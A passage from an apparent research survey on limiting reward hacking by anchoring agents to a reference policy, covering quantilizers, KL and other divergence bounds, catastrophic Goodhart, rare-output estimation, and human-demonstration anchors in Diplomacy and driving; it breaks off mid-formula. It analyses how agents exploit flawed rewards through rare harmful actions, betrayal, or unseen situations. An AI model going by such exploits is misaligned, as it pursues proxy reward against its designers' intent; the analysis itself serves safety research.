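Another weakness is that the cap applies only to a single choice. Suppose a disaster takes three successive actions, each of which the reference takes 1% of the time, so it completes the sequence once in a million tries. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ that picks each action separately could take all three with certainty, provided the proxy ranks each one first. If it picked a whole three-step plan at once, its probability of causing the disaster would be at most 0.01%. MIRI mentions that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to multi-step decision problems with finitely many states,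 and shows that computing the resulting policy takes polynomial time, so it is not much harder in principle than ordinary optimization.

In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who proposed a rival approach to risk-averse AI said that training a large network to be a quantilizer is an open problem. Designers can get a similar cap on the probability of a harmful action without training, by drawing 100 actions from the reference and carrying out the one with the highest proxy reward. The harmful action can be chosen only if it is among the 100 draws, so its probability is at most $100p$, where $p$ is its probability under the reference. But every decision requires 100 draws.

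### The same distance under other measures

Most training limits a divergence from the reference policy but not the ratio between the agent's and the reference's probabilities for each action. A fair comparison therefore allows another agent to diverge from the reference as much as the 0.01-quantilizer does. With $q=0.01$, the quantilizer's KL divergence is $\ln(1/q)$, or 4.6 nats, its chi-squared divergence is $1/q-1=99$, and its total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is $1-q=0.99$.

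We can find the worst case at each distance by grouping the actions into two outcomes, the harmful action and everything else. Grouping never increases any of these divergences, so an agent that stays within a limit over all actions also stays within it over the two outcomes. An agent can reach the limit by shifting probability to the harmful action while keeping the other actions in their old proportions.

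For a chi-squared limit $C$, the two terms combine into

$$\frac{(x-p)^2}{p(1-p)}\le C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x\le p+\sqrt{C\,p(1-p)}.$$

For a KL limit of $B$ nats, the condition is

$$x\ln\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}\le B.$$

This has no simple solution, but it implies $x\le(B+\ln 2)/\ln(1/p)$, which is close to the exact answer when $p$ is small. For a total variation limit $T$, the bound is $x\le p+T$.

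| Limit on the agent | Largest $x$ if $p$ is one in a million | Largest $x$ if $p$ is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| No action over 100 times as likely | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 1% | 0.03% |
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% |
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 76% | 52% |
| Total variation distance of 0.99 | 99% | 99% |

The last column shows that a safer reference helps little under KL. Making the harmful action a thousand times rarer in the reference only lowers the worst case at 4.6 nats from 38% to 25%, because the KL bound depends on the logarithm of $p$. The chi-squared bound depends on the square root of $p$, so the worst case falls about thirtyfold. Only the ratio cap lowers the worst case by the full factor of a thousand.

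If the reference policy takes an action with probability $p$, a KL budget of $\ln(1/p)$ is enough for the agent to take it every time. For a one-in-a-million action, that is 13.8 nats. The larger of the two budgets that Cohen and colleagues gave their agent, 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, is well above that. They advise people who fine-tune language models to watch the total KL rather than the per-token figure, which sounds strict here at less than 0.08 nats. Holding a one-in-a-million action to 1% would require a budget of about 0.08 nats for the entire episode.

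These are worst cases, and an agent reaches them only if the reward favours the harmful action. If the action earns less than the alternatives, training makes it rarer than in the reference. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ instead of a budget, a one-in-a-million action reaches a probability of 1% when it earns $9.2\beta$ more than the alternatives, and 99% when it earns $18.4\beta$ more. The relevant $p$ is the combined probability of every harmful action the reward might favour, which can be much higher than the probability of the one testers had in mind.

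### Total variation and a perfect reference

Total variation is the weakest of these limits because, as Cohen and colleagues proved, an agent maximizing reward under a total variation cap makes only reward-optimal actions more likely. An action is reward-optimal if no other action available at that point leads to more expected reward. The theorem holds whatever the quality of the reference, even if the reference is exactly the policy the designers trust.

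Total variation counts every unit of probability that the agent moves equally, wherever it goes. If the agent had given extra probability to a second-best action, it could move that probability to the best action instead and get more reward while staying at the same distance from the reference policy. The agent therefore gives all the extra probability to the best action.

Suppose the reference takes a good action with reward 5 90% of the time, a hack with reward 6 one time in a million, and a poor action with reward 1 the rest of the time. With a total variation cap of 0.1, the best policy never takes the poor action, hacks 10% of the time, and still takes the good action 90% of the time. It would be the same policy if the hack earned only 5.01. An agent with a KL penalty and $\beta=1$ moves nearly as much probability, 0.098, but almost all of it goes to the good action, which rises to 99.8%,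 and the agent hacks about three times in a million.

KL does better here because its penalty rises with the ratio of the action's probability under the agent to its probability under the reference policy. The hack's advantage of one point is too small to outweigh the penalty for making it thousands of times more common. A large enough advantage would outweigh it, so the protection depends on how large the errors in a proxy reward can be.

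### When the reward's errors have a heavy tail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, answer it by looking at the whole distribution of rewards under the reference. They write the proxy reward $U$ as the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$. The answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

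Their first theorem says that if the rewards under the reference are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy earns an average reward as high as one likes at a KL divergence as small as one likes. The proof constructs the policy. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of rewards above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. The average reward then rises by roughly $c$ or more, because the agent gets more than $t$ a fraction $c/t$ of the time. The KL cost is at most about

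$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{reward}>t)}.$$

When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the penalty goes to zero as $t$ rises, while the gain remains.

Suppose the reference policy scores more than $t$ points with probability $1/t^3$. An agent that scores above 1,000 points 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.15 nats. If it instead scores above 100,000 points 0.01% of the time, it still gains at least 10 points on average, but the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. With a light tail of $e^{-t}$, the same two strategies have divergences of 9.9 and 10.0 nats, so aiming for rarer, higher scores doesn't reduce the divergence.

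The heavy-tailed agent's chi-squared divergence instead rises, from about 100,000 in the first strategy to 10 million in the second. By the inequality behind Theorem 5.1, capping that divergence limits the gain in average reward whenever the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy is finite, as it is here.

Kwa and colleagues prove that as a policy's KL divergence from the reference goes to zero, the average of any light-tailed quantity approaches its average under the reference. If the true reward is light-tailed and the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward ends up no higher than the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The name is a little strong, since an agent that only matches the reference has done no damage.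 But the theorem also applies to harm. If the losses that the reference can cause are heavy-tailed, some policies at a tiny KL distance from it cause enormous average losses, and the designers are relying on the proxy not giving those policies high reward.

Changing the optimization method doesn't remove the problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider sampling from the reference and keeping only outcomes whose reward exceeds some threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the reward's error is independent of the true reward and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true reward of the kept outcomes falls back to the reference's own average as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's cap on harm still holds, but a very small $q$ then brings extra risk with no benefit.

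If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This can fail without independence. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every level of true reward but varies only where the true reward is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then picks outcomes from that mediocre range, because a large positive error is the easiest way to score highly. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true performance fell under heavy optimization against small reward models.

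They then measured two actual reward models, which are networks trained to score text as people would. One was a small model built on Pythia 1.4B and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. The models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, hence light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. Because sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24 points, against 0.33 for the chat model's usual output, and the chat model's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. An agent that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise its average reward by about 0.02 points. If the rewards were exactly normal, the same divergence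 could raise the average by five standard deviations.

That is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general, since both are small by current standards and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. A light tail in the total reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, a light tail in the error. A checker that returns only pass or fail is safe from this failure because its errors can't exceed one point, though the two-outcome bounds still apply to it.

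Even with a heavy tail, training may not find the policies in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed $\beta$ the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, which might allow real improvement. They are more worried about a KL cap. An agent at its cap can raise its proxy reward further by making its rare hacks more extreme, and it can stay within the cap by letting the quality of its ordinary behaviour fall back towards the reference's. Clipping the reward prevents this but can cause other errors. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to avoid a huge loss.

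### Estimating a probability that sampling never shows

Every bound in this section depends on $p$, which is unknown for a rare action. If testers sample the reference $n$ times and see nothing bad, they can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 clean samples, that limit is 0.03%. If $p$ is 0.03%, the worst-case probability of the action is 3% for the 0.01-quantilizer and about 65% for an agent with a KL divergence limit of 4.6 nats. Showing with the same confidence that $p$ is below one in a million takes three million clean samples. A chatbot that failed at that rate and answered a billion requests a day would still fail about a thousand times a day.

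Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for better ways than counting to estimate how often a model outputs a given token. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and always took the top-ranked next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. For each model and input distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true frequencies, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so few that plain sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

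Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution under which the event is common, then weight each hit by the ratio of the input's probability under the original distribution to its probability under the new one. One way they build the new distribution is to multiply each input's original probability by $\exp(s/T)$, where $s$ is the model's score for the target token and $T$ is a constant. This is the formula for the KL-regularized agent, with $s$ as the reward and $T$ as $\beta$, so the process that can make a rare action common in training also lets testers find it.

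The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolate into its tail, without searching for a triggering input. The more elaborate one splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

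Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the event. If the search fails, the estimate is zero, which is the most dangerous error in a safety test. Their scoring rule reflects this danger by penalizing underestimates more heavily. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, the loss is $p/\hat p-\ln(p/\hat p)-1$, which is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate.

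An estimate of exactly zero makes that loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve before scoring them, and fitting the curve required the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They replace the loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate. They also find that extrapolation treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be, and that this mostly leads to overestimates for rare events.

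The paper's own method estimates a very small probability in stages, as a product of larger ones, just as a one-in-a-million chance is the product of six one-in-ten chances. At each stage it keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, and shifts the copies slightly to explore nearby, using a model of ordinary activations to keep them realistic. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the best extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is arguably a welcome bias when vetting a reference policy.

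These estimates all concern single tokens from tiny models, and the probabilities are over inputs. For a reference policy, designers also want to know how often the model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Angell, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues estimate this directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), again with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by steering its internal activations, sample answers from it, and reweight them to recover the original model's probability. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, where 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The estimate can still miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. Reweighting also requires the probabilities that both versions give to each answer, which outsiders often can't get. *Quantifying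 Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers the case where testers can't see inside the model.

How accurately testers need to estimate $p$ depends on how the agent is limited. Suppose they estimate one in a million and the true value is one in 100,000. The worst case for the 0.01-quantilizer rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. For an agent limited to 4.6 nats of KL divergence, it rises from 38% to 46%, so a better estimate would hardly have changed the designers' decision. Wu and Hilton hope eventually to train models to reduce the estimated probability of a bad output. That would help most under a ratio cap, where each tenfold reduction in $p$ also lowers the agent's worst case tenfold.

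## Human demonstrations as the reference

An agent held near a reference by a KL limit is safest when the reference almost never does the harmful thing. Recorded human behaviour is an obvious candidate, since few drivers, for example, ever park on an on-ramp. Researchers have anchored agents to people mostly in games and simulated driving, where they can score the result. They usually wanted an agent that gets along with people, not specifically one that resists a flawed reward. The two aims overlap because leaving out human conventions is a very common flaw in rewards.

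### From recordings to a penalty

Researchers record people, fit a model to the recordings, and then penalize the agent for departing from that model. Making the recordings usable takes some judgment. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used nine-second traffic scenes recorded by sensors on Waymo's cars. The scenes contain positions but no pedal or steering-wheel movements, so the researchers inferred the acceleration and steering that would have produced each motion, then rounded the result to one of 651 combinations.

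The 2024 study used only the path of the car carrying the sensors, because the recorded positions of surrounding cars are noisier. That choice also determined whose driving was imitated. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), which used the same dataset, notes that an expert drove the recording car and that there are no guarantees about how well the people around it drove. In the 2024 study, a policy trained to imitate recording cars reached its goal in 73% of scenes, against 48% for one trained to imitate randomly chosen vehicles. Some of that gap comes from noise in the data and some may come from worse driving, but the comparison can't separate the two.

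The fitting step is ordinary supervised learning, which in this setting goes by the name of behavioural cloning. The researchers adjust a network $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to minimize

$$-\sum_{(s,a)}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s),$$

where the sum runs over the recorded states and actions. This gives the recorded actions as high a probability as possible. They then freeze the network and use it as the reference.

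The two driving studies above use $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the opposite direction from the penalty described earlier, which averages over the reference's actions instead of the agent's. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, give one reason to choose this direction, which is that designers can't compute the earlier one if they have a demonstrator's recorded actions but not the probabilities behind them.

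Reversing the divergence matters for safety. Suppose an agent spends half its time on an action the reference never takes, and otherwise copies the reference. The reversed divergence is then only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the usual one is infinite. If the reference takes an action one time in a million, a limit of 4.6 nats on the reversed divergence lets the agent take it 99% of the time, while the same limit on the usual divergence allows 38%. So the driving results show that a human anchor can improve behaviour, but they don't test the safety case for KL divergence in its usual direction.

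### Diplomacy

The Diplomacy agents use the usual direction. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. Units can support another player's units, and cooperation is almost essential even though only one player can win. The agents played the "no-press" version, in which players can communicate only through their moves.

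*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds the penalty during search, when a program looks ahead from the current position to choose its move. The program samples up to 30 likely actions for each player from an imitator of human play, estimates how well each action would turn out, and repeatedly adjusts all players' action probabilities. Each player maximizes expected score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the imitator, so $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$.

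They measured strength by playing one copy of the program against six copies of the imitator, and human-likeness by how often its top choice matched a human's in 226 games it hadn't seen. With $\lambda=0.1$, it predicted human choices about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda=0.001$, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% on score and 6% on prediction. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore made the program stronger, presumably because it better predicted what the other players would do.

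Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, makes those expectations harder to keep. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added the penalty to self-play and trained two agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High. During training, each simulated player draws its $\lambda$ at random, so some players stay close to human play while others focus more on maximizing their score. Diplodocus-Low trained with values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

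In matches among programs, where an even share of the score is 14%, the two agents averaged 29% and 28%. An agent called DORA, which used no human data, averaged 13%. Another, DNVI, started from the human imitator but had no penalty for moving away from it. It averaged 15%, so starting from a human reference evidently did little good without that penalty. Both DORA and DNVI drifted further from human play as training went on.

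The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and nobody knew which player was the program.

| Agent | Average score, with one standard error | Rank among 43 with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

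Bakhtin and colleagues warn that these margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, or even that it beats BRBot. BRBot trained against six players that play almost exactly like the human imitator, but was not itself penalized for departing from the imitator. Its sixth place suggests that much of the benefit comes from a good model of people. The main evidence that Diplodocus is better than BRBot comes from the matches among programs, where BRBot averaged 18%.

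After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own moves with $\lambda=0.0001$, which ties it only loosely to human play. By the formula for the KL-regularized solution, an action that people take once in a million times becomes as likely as a common one if it raises the expected score, which runs from 0 to 1, by just 0.0014. With $\lambda=0.1$, the same action couldn't exceed about 2% even if it raised the expected score from 0 to 1. The search considers at most 30 actions per player on each turn, which leaves out most rare ones, but a network that self-play has already changed proposes those candidates. The $\lambda$ in Diplodocus was chosen for playing strength, and it holds the agent much too loosely to human play for a designer concerned about rare actions.

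According to Jacob and colleagues, AlphaStar, a 2019 program that reached expert human level at StarCraft II, began self-play from a policy that imitated people, with a KL penalty for diverging from it. The penalty was meant to help the program explore and keep its range of strategies. Both benefits come from the range of play that the human data covers, and they don't require the recorded players to be trustworthy in any other sense.

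### Driving

Self-play can teach driving agents, like Diplomacy agents, conventions that work among copies of the agent and fail with everyone else, such as driving much closer together than people find comfortable. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained their agents in 200 scenes, with an anchor built from 30 minutes of human driving. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, and a car was removed from the scene if it crashed or left the road.

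When the anchored agent controlled every car in the training scenes, it reached its goal 93% of the time, collided 3.0% of the time and left the road 3.5% of the time. An agent without the penalty did about as well, with collisions at 4.0%. The two agents differed in traffic made up of recorded human drivers and in realism, where the anchored agent stayed 60% closer on average to the paths people had driven.

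Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with far more training (20 billion simulated steps) and a reward that also subtracted 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The table shows results from both studies in scenes the agents had not seen, where all other road users replay recorded human movements. The agent controlled a randomly chosen vehicle in the 2024 study and the recording car in the 2026 study, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

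| Agent | Reached its goal safely | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: imitator alone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| 2024: self-play, no penalty | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| 2024: self-play with human penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| 2026: imitator alone | 37.1% | — | — |
| 2026: self-play, no penalty | 96.7% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 2026: self-play with human penalty | 96.8% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

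The replayed cars can't react, and some drive into the agent from behind. When only collisions the agent caused are counted, the rate in the 2026 study was 0.7% with the penalty and 2.1% without it. An imitation-learning model trained on 52 days of driving had a rate of 1.6%. The anchored agent's crashes were also milder. The share with an impact above 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. In this comparison, the anchored agent's at-fault rate was 0.6%.

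However, the last column shows that the penalty made the agent leave the road more often in both studies. In the 2026 study, this cancelled out the gain from fewer collisions, so the overall success rate hardly changed. With 30 hours of recordings instead of 30 minutes, the success rate reached 97.6%. The 2024 imitator left the road in a fifth of scenes, so the agents may well have learned some of this behaviour from their references, although the margins of error in the 2026 study are wide enough to leave room for doubt.

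The penalty also corrected a flaw in the reward. Because later rewards count for less, an agent earns more by arriving sooner. The unanchored agent rushed, finishing in 38 steps on average by swerving around other cars and squeezing through gaps. The anchored agent took 64 steps, kept larger distances and gave way at intersections, although the reward had no terms for these behaviors.

Still, the 30-minute imitator succeeded in only 37% of scenes on its own, too few to trust it to drive. The agent did much better because the reward already punished crashing and the penalty for deviating from the imitator was small. Most of the agent's safety here came from the reward, while the human reference made its driving more human-like. A reference meant to protect against a bad reward would have to provide that safety itself.

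*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much better reference, a large model of human driving that takes in the whole scene, while the agent observes only its surroundings. On a standard realism score, which compares simulated traffic with held-out human driving, the agent reached 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play without the reference and 0.766 for the reference model itself. *SPACeR* penalizes the usual KL divergence from the reference and also rewards the agent for actions that are likely under it. With this anchor, removing the reward for reaching the goal did not reduce performance, which suggests that a good enough reference can partly replace the task reward as well as make the driving more humanlike.

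### How much demonstrations help in theory

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) works out how far recordings can speed up learning. It assumes $N$ independent recordings of one expert, whose average total reward falls short of the best possible by at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{E}}$. The agent then trains with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ toward an imitator of that expert, and training stops within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ of the best penalized score. The agent's shortfall in reward is then at most

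$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{E}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{E}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{E}}$ is the expert's policy and the divergence adds up over a whole episode.

The proof uses the fact that the expert is one of the policies the agent could adopt. The expert's penalized score is its reward minus the last term. The agent's penalized score is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ below that, and its reward is at least its penalized score because a KL penalty is never negative. If the expert is 2 points short of the best, the imitator is half a nat from the expert, $\lambda=2$ and training stops 1 point early, then the agent is at most $2 + 2 \times 0.5 + 1 = 4$ points short.

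More recordings bring the imitator closer to the expert. The divergence shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so designers can raise $\lambda$ in proportion to $N$ without loosening the bound. A heavier penalty also leaves the agent with less to find out by trial and error. For a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the number of training episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward is at most of order

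$$\frac{H^6S^3A^2}{N\,\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Twice as many recordings halve this bound. Without recordings, the known bounds also scale with $1/\varepsilon^2$ but have no $N$ to divide by.

This result requires the expert to be within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best. A mediocre driver doesn't meet that condition, even if an imitator copies a million recordings of them accurately. If the recorded people differ in skill, the condition applies to their average shortfall. For example, if nine in ten are perfect and the rest each fall 20 points short, the average shortfall is 2 points.

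The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct. If the reward is faulty, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will efficiently become good at earning that faulty reward. The paper extends the result to rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of episodes, with the same dependence on $N$. In that setting, the imitator generates the episodes that people compare, and the result requires enough recordings and enough comparisons.

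### When demonstrators make mistakes or cheat

Real demonstrators fall short of that expert in various ways, and what becomes of a fault depends on how the reward treats it.

Training tends to remove faults that reduce reward. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the human actions they had inferred, the car left the road more than 12% of the time. Agents anchored to a model of those actions did so only 2–4% of the time in the training scenes, because leaving the road ended any chance of reaching the goal. Most of the replay errors probably came from how the actions were inferred rather than from the drivers, since a replay in the 2026 study, which reconstructed the actions differently, left the road in about 1% of scenes. Designers should check that their recordings show what people did before blaming or praising the demonstrators.

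Averaging over many people also removes some mistakes. Jacob and colleagues discuss Maia, a family of chess programs that imitate players of a given rating. The weakest versions seem to outplay the people they learned from, because picking the move most players would make removes one player's odd blunders, though not the blunders most players share. The strongest version plays well below the players it imitates except in very fast games, but that gap comes more from flaws in the imitation than from the demonstrators.

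Habits that make no difference to the reward persist, like any other bias in a reference. Faults that the task rewards are more troublesome, and Diplomacy has many of them. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an imitator on more than 150,000 human games and described players as gaining resources through "a mix of teamwork and betrayal". An anchor to such games penalizes betrayal only lightly, because people do it often. If people betray an ally at one opportunity in ten, an agent that betrays every time is only $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, from the reference on each of those choices. If betrayal adds 0.02 to the expected score, a penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ lets its frequency rise only from 10% to 12%, but with the $\lambda$ of 0.0001 that Diplodocus uses, the agent would betray practically always.

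Experts disagreed about whether the real agents behaved this way. Bakhtin and colleagues had three expert players each review seven anonymized games per agent. One praised Diplodocus-High for letting weak allies survive when it had units in position to stab them. Another found the same agent "very much in it for itself" and said it was the one they would least like to work with. One expert complained that BRBot, which had no penalty, signalled friendship to everybody and still stabbed when it had the chance. All three chose one of the Diplodocus agents as their preferred partner, so the human anchor seems to have helped with cooperation. But each expert reviewed too few games to establish how often an agent betrayed its allies.

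An agent that betrays others in Diplomacy can fairly be defended as a player, since the rules allow betrayal and everyone expects it. The recordings are still a problem for a designer who wants a reference for something other than winning at Diplomacy, because they contain the betrayals but not the players' understanding that this is only a game. These games also had no messages, so they offer no evidence on whether an agent anchored to human players would learn to lie in words.

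### What recordings can establish

Papadopoulos and Vouros use demonstrations to convey unwritten rules. Their agent maximizes its reward while an automatically adjusted penalty pushes it to stay within a set distance of the demonstrator. They assume that the demonstrator obeys the rules and performs the task nearly as well as the rules permit. They point out that an agent that imitates the demonstrator perfectly will break the rules as often as the demonstrator did.

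Designers can check part of that assumption by searching the recordings for a particular behavior, which they can't do for a policy they haven't observed. If they don't find the behavior, how much they can conclude depends on the number of recordings. The 30-minute driving set has 200 clips. Even if none contains a crash, designers can conclude with 95% confidence only that such drivers crash in fewer than 1.5% of clips, and that limit is higher than the agent's measured at-fault collision rate of 0.7%. For a behavior that never appears in 150,000 Diplomacy games, the corresponding limit is one in 50,000.

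When a behavior is absent from human recordings, it may also be because the people recorded never had occasion to do it. To learn whether drivers avoid parking on ramps, designers should count the drivers who reached a ramp, and preferably those who had something to gain by stopping there. Recordings don't show what the same people would do with a stronger incentive, and a reinforcement-learning agent has a strong incentive to behave badly whenever its reward is wrong.

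Human demonstrations also don't cover situations that no demonstrator was in. Papadopoulos and Vouros compare the agent with the demonstrator only in recorded states, so their penalty doesn't directly constrain what the agent does elsewhere. The driving studies apply the penalty in every state the agent reaches. Some of these states are very unusual because self-play begins with nearly random driving, and there the penalty depends on the imitation model's prediction of what a person would do. Chang and colleagues argue that their large reference model gives useful guidance in such states. That is plausible for a model trained on so much data, but the realism score is a weak test of the claim because it compares the agent with ordinary recorded traffic.

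For a problem with finitely many states, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* gives the guess exactly. The imitator's probability for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A},$$

where $n(s)$ counts the recorded visits to the state at that step of the episode and $n(s,a)$ counts the visits on which people chose $a$. In a state that nobody visited, every action gets the same probability, $1/A$, so the imitator is no better an anchor there than a random policy.

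The added 1 in the formula keeps the divergence from the expert finite by giving every action a nonzero probability, including actions people never chose. If 1,000 recorded drivers passed a point with four available actions and none of them parked, the imitator still parks there about once in a thousand times. An agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 4.6 nats at that point could park about 75% of the time.

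## When a learned imitator stands in for the demonstrator

As those thousand drivers show, an agent that stays close to an imitator can do things that no demonstrator did. More recordings bring the imitator closer to the demonstrator in situations that people often encountered. Cohen and colleagues argue that more recordings barely help in new situations, and that an agent can wait for a new situation to arise.

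### Why two small distances don't add up

Fitting the imitator $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to recordings of the demonstrator $\pi_{\mathrm{D}}$ makes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{D}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ small. A penalty or budget on the agent $\pi$ keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ small. The designers want $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{D}})$ to be small, but the other two being small doesn't guarantee this, because KL divergence, unlike distance on a map, doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

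Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to prove that an agent can stay close to an accurate imitator and still be far from the demonstrator. The demonstrator never shows heads. The imitator shows heads with probability $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is any number between 0 and 1, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then zero, and the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon/2)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. But the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, however small $\varepsilon$ is, because the agent sometimes shows heads and the demonstrator never does.

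The gap is also large when every probability is positive and the divergences are finite. Suppose the demonstrator parks on the ramp once in a billion times and the imitator once in a thousand. The demonstrator is only 0.001 nats from the imitator, but an agent that parks there half the time is 2.8 nats from the imitator and 9.7 nats from the demonstrator.

An exact identity shows where the difference comes from:

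$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{D}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{D}}(y)}\right].$$

The last term measures how much the imitator overestimates the probability of the actions that the agent takes. Behavioural cloning does little to control this error, because it scores the imitator only on actions the demonstrator took. Giving too much probability to an action that never appears in the recordings lowers the imitator's score only slightly, by leaving less probability for the recorded actions. A reward can then push the agent toward the actions whose probability the imitator overestimates.

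### A new event and a short program

How much an imitator overrates unseen actions depends on how it learns. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized learner called Solomonoff induction. It starts with every computer program that could predict the demonstrator's actions and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. Each time the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program had assigned to that action. The learner's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can run this procedure in full, but it is a standard formal model of careful learning with a preference for simple explanations.

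Their Theorem 1 concerns the moment when something happens for the first time. An event here is anything that a program can recognise in the history so far. One of their examples is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event $E$, and $K(U)$ the length of the shortest program that computes the agent's reward. Pick any target for the expected reward that is below the best achievable. When $E$ happens for the first time, some policy beats the target, and its KL divergence from the imitator over the whole rest of the episode is at most

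$$\Delta\ln 2\ \text{nats},\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(N)+d.$$

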